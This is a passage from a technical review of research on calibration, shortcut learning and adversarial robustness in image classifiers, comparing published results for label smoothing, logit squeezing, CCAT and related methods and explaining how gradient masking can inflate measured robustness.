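To see why this can rule out shortcuts more generally, take a linear classifier with two equally common classes and Gaussian features. In environment $i$, let $m_i$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores and $v_i$ the variance of the scores within each class. If the averages are equally far from zero on either side, the true log-odds at a score of $s$ are

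$$\frac{m_i}{v_i}\,s$$

A single classifier can be calibrated everywhere only if $m_i/v_i$ doesn't vary. Suppose the stable feature and the shortcut each have a weight of 1 and a variance of 1. The stable feature separates the classes by 2 in both hospitals, while the shortcut separates them by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second. The ratio is then 4/2 = 2 in the first hospital and 3/2 = 1.5 in the second, so a score of 1 means an 88% chance of illness in the first and 82% in the second. Setting the shortcut's weight to zero makes the ratio 2 in both.

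The ratios in two environments can still match by coincidence. If the shortcut's variance in the first hospital were 1.67, both ratios would be 1.5, and the classifier could be calibrated in both while using the shortcut. The theorem therefore requires more than twice as many environments as shortcut features, so at least three for one feature and 21 for ten. The environments must also differ enough to exclude such coincidences, a condition that almost every set of environments meets. A linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives every shortcut feature zero weight.

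The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and that the class proportions and the distribution of stable features within each class are the same in every environment. A classifier that always reports the overall rate of illness is also calibrated in every environment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, and training must reward accuracy as well.

### Does it work on real data?

Wald and colleagues compared three ways of calibrating a trained network. The first uses the pooled data to fit a single non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. The second chooses the curve that does best in its worst environment. The third retrains the top layers with a penalty on calibration error, summed over the environments. The table gives accuracies for networks that started from standard training.

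| Test | Original | Pooled curve | Worst-environment curve | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tissue slides, unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, average over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The penalty did best on all three. But calibration on the pooled data, which gives no assurance about shortcuts, produced half of the gain on tissue slides and four-fifths of the gain on CivilComments. Both tasks have two classes, so calibrating with a non-decreasing curve can change an answer only by moving the cut-off between them. These parts of the gain therefore came from a better cut-off and not from any change to the network's features.

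The satellite images are better evidence for the theory, because the pooled curve added only half a point there, while the penalty added 11.5. But the theorem covers linear models, and real images may have far more possible shortcuts than a dataset has environments. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem as a motivation for the method, not a full justification.

Calibration in each environment may also help in choosing between networks. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST with three methods and various settings, and found a correlation of −0.92 between the average ECE over the training environments and accuracy on the reversed colours. Someone tuning spectral decoupling on this task could have used this average instead of the test data. The usual ECE on pooled data would not work for this, as the colour-only classifier shows.

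### When one over-confident network dominates an average

Confidence also matters when networks are combined. In a three-class example from Lin and colleagues, two networks have learned the same stable feature but different shortcuts. For a picture from the first class, one network outputs logits of (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the other (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both predict the wrong class, but their average, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives the right one because the shortcuts point to different classes.

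Averaging fails if one network is much more confident than the other. Multiplying the second network's logits by five gives (2, 0, 3), and the average becomes (1.2, 0.3, 1.5). The third class now has the highest average, which repeats the second network's mistake.

Such an imbalance arose when Lin and colleagues averaged the pre-trained network CLIP with an over-confident fine-tuned copy of it. On ImageNet-A, the copy's average confidence was above 70%, but its accuracy was only 37%. Fine-tuning with label smoothing or Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the over-confidence. The table gives average accuracy on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, where the original CLIP scored 58.1%.

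| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned copy alone | Averaged with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Both | 56.6% | 64.9% |

About three-fifths of the improvement from 63.0% to 64.9% came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed.

Mixup also made the fine-tuned copy more accurate, so Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of confidence. They kept the fine-tuning the same and reduced the copy's share in the average, which raised accuracy to 64.1%. This suggests that balance accounts for more than half of the gain, but they picked the best share separately for each shifted test set, which probably inflates the result. Reducing the copy's share in the last layer alone, which is close to temperature scaling, gave no improvement.

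Averaging doesn't remove any shortcut, and it helps only if the networks have learned different ones. Lin and colleagues built a digit task with 32 coloured patches, each a separate shortcut. At a moderate level of shift, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and combining their outputs gave 78.6%. When there was only one coloured patch, both networks learned it, and combining them helped little.

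## Do confidence penalties protect against adversarial attacks?

Confidence penalties often make a network look much harder to attack. Under FGSM or a short run of PGD, a network trained with label smoothing can keep more than half of its accuracy, while a standard network loses nearly all of it. But most of this resistance disappeared when researchers used more steps, new starting points or adversarial examples made on another network, because the penalties had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find.

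### Why smaller logits might help

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, started from a simple estimate of how much an attacker has to change a picture. Let $z_y$ be the correct class's logit and $z_j$ that of another class. If both change linearly with the pixels, a single FGSM-style step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the lead $z_y - z_j$ by $\varepsilon$ times the summed difference between the two gradients. The prediction changes once this exceeds the lead, so the smallest sufficient step is

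$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values over all pixels. Attacks on CIFAR-10 can usually change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the correct class leads by 4.5 and the gradient differences add up to 300, the estimate is 0.015, which is below the 0.031 limit, so such an attack should succeed.

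Lower confidence alone doesn't help. Dividing every logit by six cuts the lead to 0.75 and the gradient sum to 50, so the estimate stays at 0.015. To help, a penalty has to shrink the gradients proportionally more than the lead. With a lead of 0.75, the gradient sum would have to fall to about 24 for the network to withstand the usual attack.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the lead but shrinks the gradients much more. They hoped to get the same effect with less computation by shrinking the logits directly, using either label smoothing or logit squeezing, which is almost the same penalty as spectral decoupling.

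Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, showed that label smoothing is itself a penalty on the lead. If it moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability to the wrong classes, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log p_y + \alpha\,(z_y - \bar{z}_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average logit of the wrong classes.

The linear estimate works well only in some cases. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55% accuracy under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was 56%. On MNIST, where the attack could change pixels by 0.3, the estimate predicted 57%, but the measured accuracy was 95%.

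### The reported gains

Several papers reported large gains. Summers and Dinneen (2019) tested a very small amount of smoothing, 0.01, in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used 0.9 in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. The table also includes results for spectral decoupling from *Gradient Starvation* and for RCAD from Setlur and colleagues. All figures are accuracies under attack.

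| Method | Dataset | Attack | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, 0.01 | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Label smoothing, 0.9 | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0% | 75.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | CIFAR-100 | PGD | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| RCAD | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| RCAD | CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 67.4% | 74.5% |

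These gains barely reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, for example, clean accuracy was 92.9% with spectral decoupling and 92.8% without it. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points.

The attacks differed in strength, as the column for standard training shows. One-step FGSM reduced the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's undefended CIFAR-10 network to 6.1%, but Setlur and colleagues' undefended network still scored 88.3% under their version of FGSM. If an attack hardly harms an undefended network, higher accuracy under that attack is weak evidence that a confidence penalty protects the network.

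Protection also depends on the type of attack. Summers and Dinneen found that as smoothing increased, accuracy rose much more slowly under PGD than under FGSM. In their tests, Mixup, which also softens the labels, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 30.8%, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD stayed at 0%.

Shafahi and colleagues found no benefit from the penalties alone. On MNIST, networks trained with smoothing of 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 all had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Smoothing had shrunk the gradients, but it had shrunk the correct class's lead just as much. When they added random noise to the training images, accuracy reached at most 14% with noise alone, 84% with noise and smoothing, and 79% with noise and logit squeezing. Adversarial training reached 93%.

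On CIFAR-10, squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training. Its accuracy was 52.6% under a 20-step PGD attack and 92.7% on clean images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

Goibert and Dohmatob, by contrast, reported large gains on MNIST from smoothing without noise. Their iterative attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), applies FGSM repeatedly, starting from the original picture. The table gives accuracy for three limits on how much each pixel could change.

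| Training | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing, 0.005 | 94.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |

The last column is hard to believe, because doubling the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the attacker turn black and white pixels into similar greys, yet the smoothed network lost only 0.2 points. It is more likely that the attack got stuck. Shafahi and colleagues started PGD from a random point near the picture, which may be why smoothing failed completely in their tests, although their networks also differed.

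### How an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

Gradient masking occurs when attacks fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples still exist. It can happen when small changes to an image barely affect the correct class's lead over the other classes.

Suppose the lead is 0.70, and the attacker can move the picture one unit to the left or right. On the right, the lead dips to 0.69 and then recovers. On the left, it rises to 0.71 and then drops to −0.70, where the network misclassifies the picture. PGD follows the gradient at the starting point, so it moves right, where the lead initially falls, and gets stuck at 0.69. An attack that starts to the left of the 0.71 peak can find the misclassification.

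Heavy label smoothing seems to create surfaces like this. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads the others by only 0.75. Summers and Dinneen found that heavy smoothing shrank the range of the logits from about 20 to 1.2 and concentrated them around two values. If the lead is almost constant near the training data, small bumps can determine the direction of the gradient.

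A flat surface also makes the linear estimate too optimistic. With a lead of 0.75 and a gradient sum of 5, the estimated distance to a mistake is 0.15, almost five times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10. If the lead drops steeply just outside the flat region, the real distance can still be below that limit.

The exact cause remains uncertain. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argue that smoothing weakens the gradients during training, so the loss surface becomes smooth close to the training data but not further away. Their proof assumes that smoothing always weakens these gradients, but at a confidence of 0.99, smoothing of 0.1 gives a larger gradient than plain cross-entropy. Fu and colleagues wrote that they had not found the reason, and Summers and Dinneen called the mechanism elusive.

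### Stronger attacks on smoothed networks

Fu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to break label smoothing. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with smoothing of 0.9, which had worked best against PGD, and compared it with an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
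| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Output Diversified Initialization | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD, transferred from a standard network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

MultiTargeted restarts PGD 18 times and aims at different wrong classes. Auto-PGD takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size as it goes. Output Diversified Initialization restarts 20 times, from points chosen to make the network's outputs vary. None of the three affected the adversarially trained network much more than ordinary PGD did, but they broke most or all of the smoothed network's defence.

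One of the two signs of gradient masking in the table is that PGD did worse with 20 steps than with 10. Each step in the 20-step attack was half as long, and Fu and colleagues suggest that longer steps help an attack escape from a wrong direction.

The other sign is the transferred attack, in which they made adversarial examples on a standard network and tested them on the smoothed one. This attack used no information about the smoothed network, yet it was far more successful than PGD, which had full access. It reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%, so the network's real robustness to changes of this size is no higher than that, even though it scored higher under PGD.

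The starting point also mattered in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a mistake and doesn't have to start near the picture. The smoothed network scored 37.8% when the attack started from the original picture, but only 8.5% when it started from a black image. The adversarially trained network scored 43.1% and 42.1% from the same two starting points.

Summers and Dinneen had seen a similar collapse when they gave PGD more steps. They also used SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients because it estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby points. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

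| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% | 48.5% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

On other datasets, smoothing failed even sooner. After 20 steps of PGD, accuracy was 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on SVHN.

The two papers report conflicting results for transferred attacks. In Summers and Dinneen's tests on CIFAR-10, examples made on a standard network reduced another standard network to 26.8% accuracy, but a smoothed one only to 66.7%, so they recommend smoothing against attackers who can't see the network. Fu and colleagues' figure of 8.2% contradicts this. Their networks were larger and they used a different amount of smoothing, but neither group tested which difference matters. On CIFAR-100, Summers and Dinneen found that smoothing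 gave little protection even against transferred examples (37.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for standard training).

### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing adds a further penalty to adversarial training. For each training picture $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, it penalises the squared difference between the two sets of logits:

$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2 = \|z(x)\|^2 - 2\,z(x)^{\top}z(x') + \|z(x')\|^2$$

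Only the middle term compares the two sets. The other two terms are ordinary penalties on the size of the logits, so part of the method's benefit might come from logit squeezing.

Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to plain adversarial training. This recovered slightly more than half of the gain from logit pairing under ten steps of PGD. Adding squeezing to logit pairing gave no further improvement and lowered accuracy.

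Two groups had already questioned the method in 2018. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated it on ImageNet and, according to Summers and Dinneen, found that it did not withstand PGD with many steps. The title of the paper by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues states their conclusion: *Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*. Fu and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to distrust the usual attacks.

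On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy didn't collapse, but its advantage over adversarial training shrank from 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD to 0.7 points under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen conclude that logit pairing probably causes some gradient masking that PGD can't detect. Because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, each SPSA accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance.

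They also combined logit pairing with squeezing, smoothing and Mixup. This version scored 51.1% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 47.9% under SPSA, 2.5 points better than adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 68.5%, which is 7.3 points worse.

### Raising measured robustness from 0% to 75%

Naseer and colleagues built a defence to show how much label smoothing can inflate a test result. They perturbed each training image by a large random amount, took one FGSM step and trained a network on the result. Without label smoothing, this network had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. With smoothing of 0.75 and no other change, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%.

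They then designed an attack guided by a second network, a surrogate without gradient masking. The attack still computes gradients through the defended network, but its loss pulls that network's logits towards the surrogate's logits on the attacked picture and pushes them away from the defended network's own logits on the clean picture.

On a larger network trained the same way, accuracy was 72.9% after 100 steps of PGD and 29.7% after 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.5% and 1.6%. Against ordinary adversarial training without smoothing, the guided attack was only slightly stronger than PGD, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 44.0% compared with 46.3%. The guided attack's general strength therefore doesn't fully explain the large drop.

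Smoothing did not cause the same masking in networks trained on ten-step attacks. Training on one-step attacks does less to stop a network from learning a loss surface on which simple attacks fail.

### What a sound test needs

A failed attack can't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. It only gives an upper limit on robustness. The following checks make that limit more believable:

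- The attack should nearly always succeed against an undefended network of the same design.
- Testers should increase the number of steps and vary the step size, loss and starting point until accuracy stops falling.
- They should include transferred examples and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.
- Accuracy should fall to zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit.
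- A picture should count as safe only if it survives every attack.

AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, follows the last rule with four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Auto-PGD, the attack reported in Fu and colleagues' table, is only one of the four. Naseer and colleagues' tests of Feature Scattering, another defence that uses heavy smoothing, show why the combination matters. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 44.8% under the first attack, which alone would have suggested that the defence worked fairly well, but 3.0%, 8.3% and 24.7% under the other three.

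Label smoothing alone clearly fails these checks, but the evidence on logit squeezing with noise is less clear. When Shafahi and colleagues increased PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps on one such CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 40.9%. Nine random restarts lowered accuracy by only about two points. Unlike the smoothed networks, this one kept much of its resistance, but it did worse than an adversarially trained network.

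Their other checks don't rule out gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change pixels without limit, and plots of the loss around eight pictures looked smooth, but PGD can still miss adversarial examples at the usual limit on a network that passes both tests. They also tried transferred examples on CIFAR-10, but made them on an adversarially trained network. Summers and Dinneen found that such examples transfer poorly to standard networks. Accuracy was 75.1% on these examples, compared with 26.8% on examples made on another standard network. A gradient-free attack would be more informative.

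The result for spectral decoupling is also doubtful. Pezeshki and colleagues' undefended network kept 30.1% accuracy at an attack strength of 0.05, while Summers and Dinneen's had 0% accuracy after five steps of PGD with a limit of 0.03. The networks differed, and the two papers may have measured attack strength differently, but the attack on spectral decoupling was probably weak. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by averaging clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which favours settings that happen to defeat that particular attack.

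Pezeshki and colleagues provide better evidence from a task with two crescents of points, where the decision boundary is visible. Spectral decoupling moved the boundary away from the training points, so it did increase the change needed to cause a mistake. No one can inspect an image network's boundary this way. They estimated its distance with PGD, and gradient masking would inflate that estimate too.

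The evidence that RCAD protects against attacks is the weakest. The results table covers only one-step FGSM, and the attack lowered the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by just 6.9 points. Setlur and colleagues give the attack's strength as 0.05 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which would mean that the changes to all the pixels add up to 0.05. If that is correct, the attack hardly altered the pictures. The test also favours RCAD, which trains on inputs shifted along the same gradient that FGSM uses.

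Some of RCAD's advantage over adversarial training under attack came from its higher clean accuracy. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-100, RCAD's accuracy fell from 30.4% on clean images to 28.1% under attack, while adversarial training's was almost unchanged, at 27.1% and 27.2%. Setlur and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not present RCAD as a leading defence.

### Robust features can still be shortcuts

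Even if giving up shortcuts makes a network harder to attack, a network that has become harder to attack hasn't necessarily given them up, because relying more on a shortcut can have the same effect.

Goibert and Dohmatob derived the most robust linear classifier for two classes when the features are independent within each class. Feature $j$ averages $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, with variance $\sigma_j^2$. If an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the best weights are proportional to

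$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(0,\,|\mu_j|-\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The classifier gives no weight to any feature whose average the attacker can cancel. Suppose the stable feature has an average of 1, the shortcut has an average of 5 and both have a variance of 1. Without an attacker, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 5. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, the classifier uses only the shortcut. It is then as robust as a linear classifier can be on data like the training set, but it gets almost every example wrong when the shortcut reverses.

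## Does training against attacks improve calibration, and does calibration help in return?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, usually makes the network less confident, but it doesn't reliably improve calibration on ordinary images. Calibration alone doesn't protect a network from attacks, but a network can be trained to assign low confidence to attacked images and reject them. Lowering confidence during adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack by a few points in some experiments and slightly lowered it in others.

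Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

For each training image, an attack such as PGD searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image. The correct class keeps its target probability of 1, so higher confidence in it still lowers the loss. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't explicitly enforce calibration under attack.

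### Inputs that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether calibration is related to how easily an image can be attacked. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change that altered each test image's predicted class, then divided the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard networks were most over-confident on the images that were easiest to attack, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero on the hardest. ImageNet showed the same general trend, but its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated.

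If a small change to an image is enough to change a network's prediction, the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. The network should be unsure about such images, but standard networks are often confident. This is a correlation across images, so it doesn't show that making a network more robust would improve its calibration.

Their method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), smooths labels most where the network is most over-confident:

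1. Attack a standard network to rank the training images by how easily they change class, and split them into ten groups. Do the same with the validation images.
2. Start with ordinary labels, so that the correct class has a target $t_r$ of 1 in every group $r$.
3. After each pass through the data, compare confidence with accuracy in each validation group, and adjust the target for the matching training group:

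$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$

4. Divide the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes.

With $\alpha$ = 0.1, if a validation group has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, its training target falls by 0.01. Ranking the training images by confidence wouldn't work, because a trained network is almost 100% confident about nearly all of them.

The table gives the ECE on ordinary and corrupted images. "One shared level" uses the same updates but doesn't divide the images into groups.

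| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| One shared level | 1.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Several standard networks, averaged | 0.9% | 2.2% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Grouping the images by how easy they are to attack, as AR-AdaLS does, helped most on corrupted CIFAR-10, where it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.6% to 6.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-100, AR-AdaLS had at most a small advantage over temperature scaling. Its ECE was 14.2% when the images were ranked once in advance and 13.2% when the ranking was updated during training, compared with 14.0% for temperature scaling.

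AR-AdaLS improved calibration but barely changed accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100, which was 52.0% with standard training and 52.1% or 52.2% with AR-AdaLS. The method trains only on clean images and is meant to improve calibration rather than defend against attacks.

### The confidence of 71 robust networks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, with a network of the same design trained without attacks. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, which is what the paper means by "less over-confident". They were also less confident in their correct answers, so this doesn't imply better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues say that the robust networks were not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

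The paper's calibration figures are hard to use. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it reports an average ECE of 0.67 for the standard networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. Most of the standard networks were about 95% accurate and very confident, which would put an ordinary ECE at around 0.05. The paper defines calibration error with an adjustable exponent, which may explain why its figure for these networks is so much higher. ECE can also mislead when accuracy is very low. A network that is always wrong with 0.2 confidence has an ECE of only 0.2, and Grabinski and colleagues warn against interpreting the measure when accuracy is below 50%.

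A more informative measure is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The next table gives this as the area under the ROC curve for one pair of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate them at all, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The Squares attack changes images at random and doesn't use gradients.

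| Network | Clean images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training made confidence a much better indicator of whether a prediction was correct under PGD attack, but a slightly worse one on clean images. Across all the networks, Grabinski and colleagues found little difference between robust and standard networks on clean images. They suspect that the robust networks overfit the kind of attack used in training.

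The comparison can't show that adversarial training caused the lower confidence. The networks in each pair share a design, but many of the robust ones also had extra training data, special losses or other changes, while none of the standard ones had extra data. The robust networks were also less accurate on clean images, often by 5 to 15 points, and a network that fits its training data less well will usually be less confident. Design matters too, because two of the standard networks and their robust counterparts all had unusually low confidence.

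### Lower confidence for larger changes

Calibration alone can't make a network robust. Temperature scaling, for example, leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the recalibrated network still misclassifies every adversarial example that the original did.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used confidence differently. Their method, CCAT, trains a network to be unsure of attacked images, so that it can refuse to classify them. Half of each batch is clean. In the other half, an attack looks for the change that gives some wrong class the highest possible confidence, and the training target depends on the size of that change:

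$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

Here $y$ is the original label written as probabilities and $K$ is the number of classes. The experiments use $\rho$ = 10. With that value and ten classes, a change one tenth the size of the limit lowers the correct class's target to 0.41. A change half the size of the limit lowers it to 0.10, the same as every other class's target.

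Ordinary adversarial training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class at every perturbation size up to a fixed limit. It sets no target beyond that limit, and slightly larger attacks often succeed. Stutz and colleagues argue that equal probabilities across classes are easier to extend to unfamiliar inputs. It makes sense for a network to remain unsure however much an image changes, but not to remain certain that the image shows a cat.

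Their theory also shows how lower targets can protect clean accuracy. Suppose there are only two inputs, exactly $\varepsilon$ apart, with different labels, and one makes up 80% of the data. An attack can turn either input into the other, so adversarial training gives each input contradictory targets. The best network then always predicts the more common label and gets 20% of the data wrong. CCAT classifies both inputs correctly if $\lambda$ is below 0.25 at that distance.

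### Accuracy with the option to reject

After training, CCAT rejects any image whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. They count an attack as successful only if the network gives a wrong answer with enough confidence to pass.

Error with rejection counts only the mistakes that are confident enough to be accepted, whereas ordinary error under attack counts them all. Suppose a network correctly accepts 100 clean images, and an attacker makes it misclassify 90 of them, but only 40 with enough confidence to pass. The ordinary error under attack is 90%, while the error with rejection is 40%. Rejection prevents the other 50 mistakes, but the user still gets no answer for those images, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system has succeeded.

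How robust CCAT appears depends heavily on the measure. It provides little defence by the usual measure, which doesn't allow the model to reject inputs. An attack on CIFAR-10 then caused errors on 95.0% of images, compared with 61.3% for ordinary adversarial training.

With rejection, it did much better, especially against attacks not used in training. The table gives error rates with rejection for both methods. Both networks were trained only on the attack in the first row.

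| Attack | SVHN: adversarial training | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on the Euclidean length of the change | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limit on the summed change | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
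| Any change to ten pixel values | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT also lost less accuracy than adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images. Without rejection, its error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for standard training. But it gave little protection on CIFAR-10 when the pixel changes were twice as large as in training. A much larger network trained with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, did better on both attacks in the first two rows (43.5% and 81.0%).

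Some of CCAT's advantage may come from gradient masking. On SVHN, PGD caused an error rate of only 5.0% against CCAT after 200 steps, but 22.8% after 1,000. Seven attacks combined, with many restarts, raised it to 39.1%. The error rate for adversarial training rose much less over the same sequence, from 46.2% to 49.9% and then 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. A better attack might also find still more errors, although their tests were unusually thorough and included several attacks that don't use gradients.

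CCAT did not improve calibration much on clean images. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as standard training, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 6.1% for standard training.

### Less certainty during adversarial training

Other researchers lower confidence on attacked images but still want the network to classify them. One reason is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) noticed in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* that the network was much more certain about attacked training images at the end of training than at that peak.

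The DAC method measures certainty as the variance of the logits on attacked images. It first adjusts the weights to reduce this variance, then makes new attacked images with the adjusted network and takes an ordinary adversarial training step. Reducing the variance is close to the logit squeezing described earlier, but DAC combines it with full adversarial training.

The table shows accuracy under attack at the last and best points in training.

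| Network and data | Attack | Last: without DAC | Last: with DAC | Best: without DAC | Best: with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 39.7% | 42.8% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 45.8% | 49.8% | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | PGD, 20 steps | 46.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | AutoAttack | 41.7% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 50.4% |

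The CIFAR-10 gains are convincing because they hold up under AutoAttack. But on SVHN, a gain of about 14 points under PGD shrank to less than one point under AutoAttack, which suggests that most of it came from gradient masking. DAC reduced robust overfitting less consistently than it raised accuracy. For the Wide ResNet, the gap between the best and last results under AutoAttack fell from 6.1 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 but rose slightly on SVHN.

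Making this adjustment too large reduces accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied DAC to an overfitted network for one more pass through the data, accuracy under attack rose as they increased the adjustment to 1.3, then fell with larger adjustments, although certainty kept dropping.

Plain label smoothing has done less well. Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested it in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), using CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra images labelled by another network. They hoped that smoothing the extra labels would limit the harm from labelling mistakes, but accuracy under a strong set of attacks fell from 58.4% to between 57.7% and 58.1%, depending on the amount of smoothing. Repeated runs without smoothing had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so the harm was small but fairly consistent.

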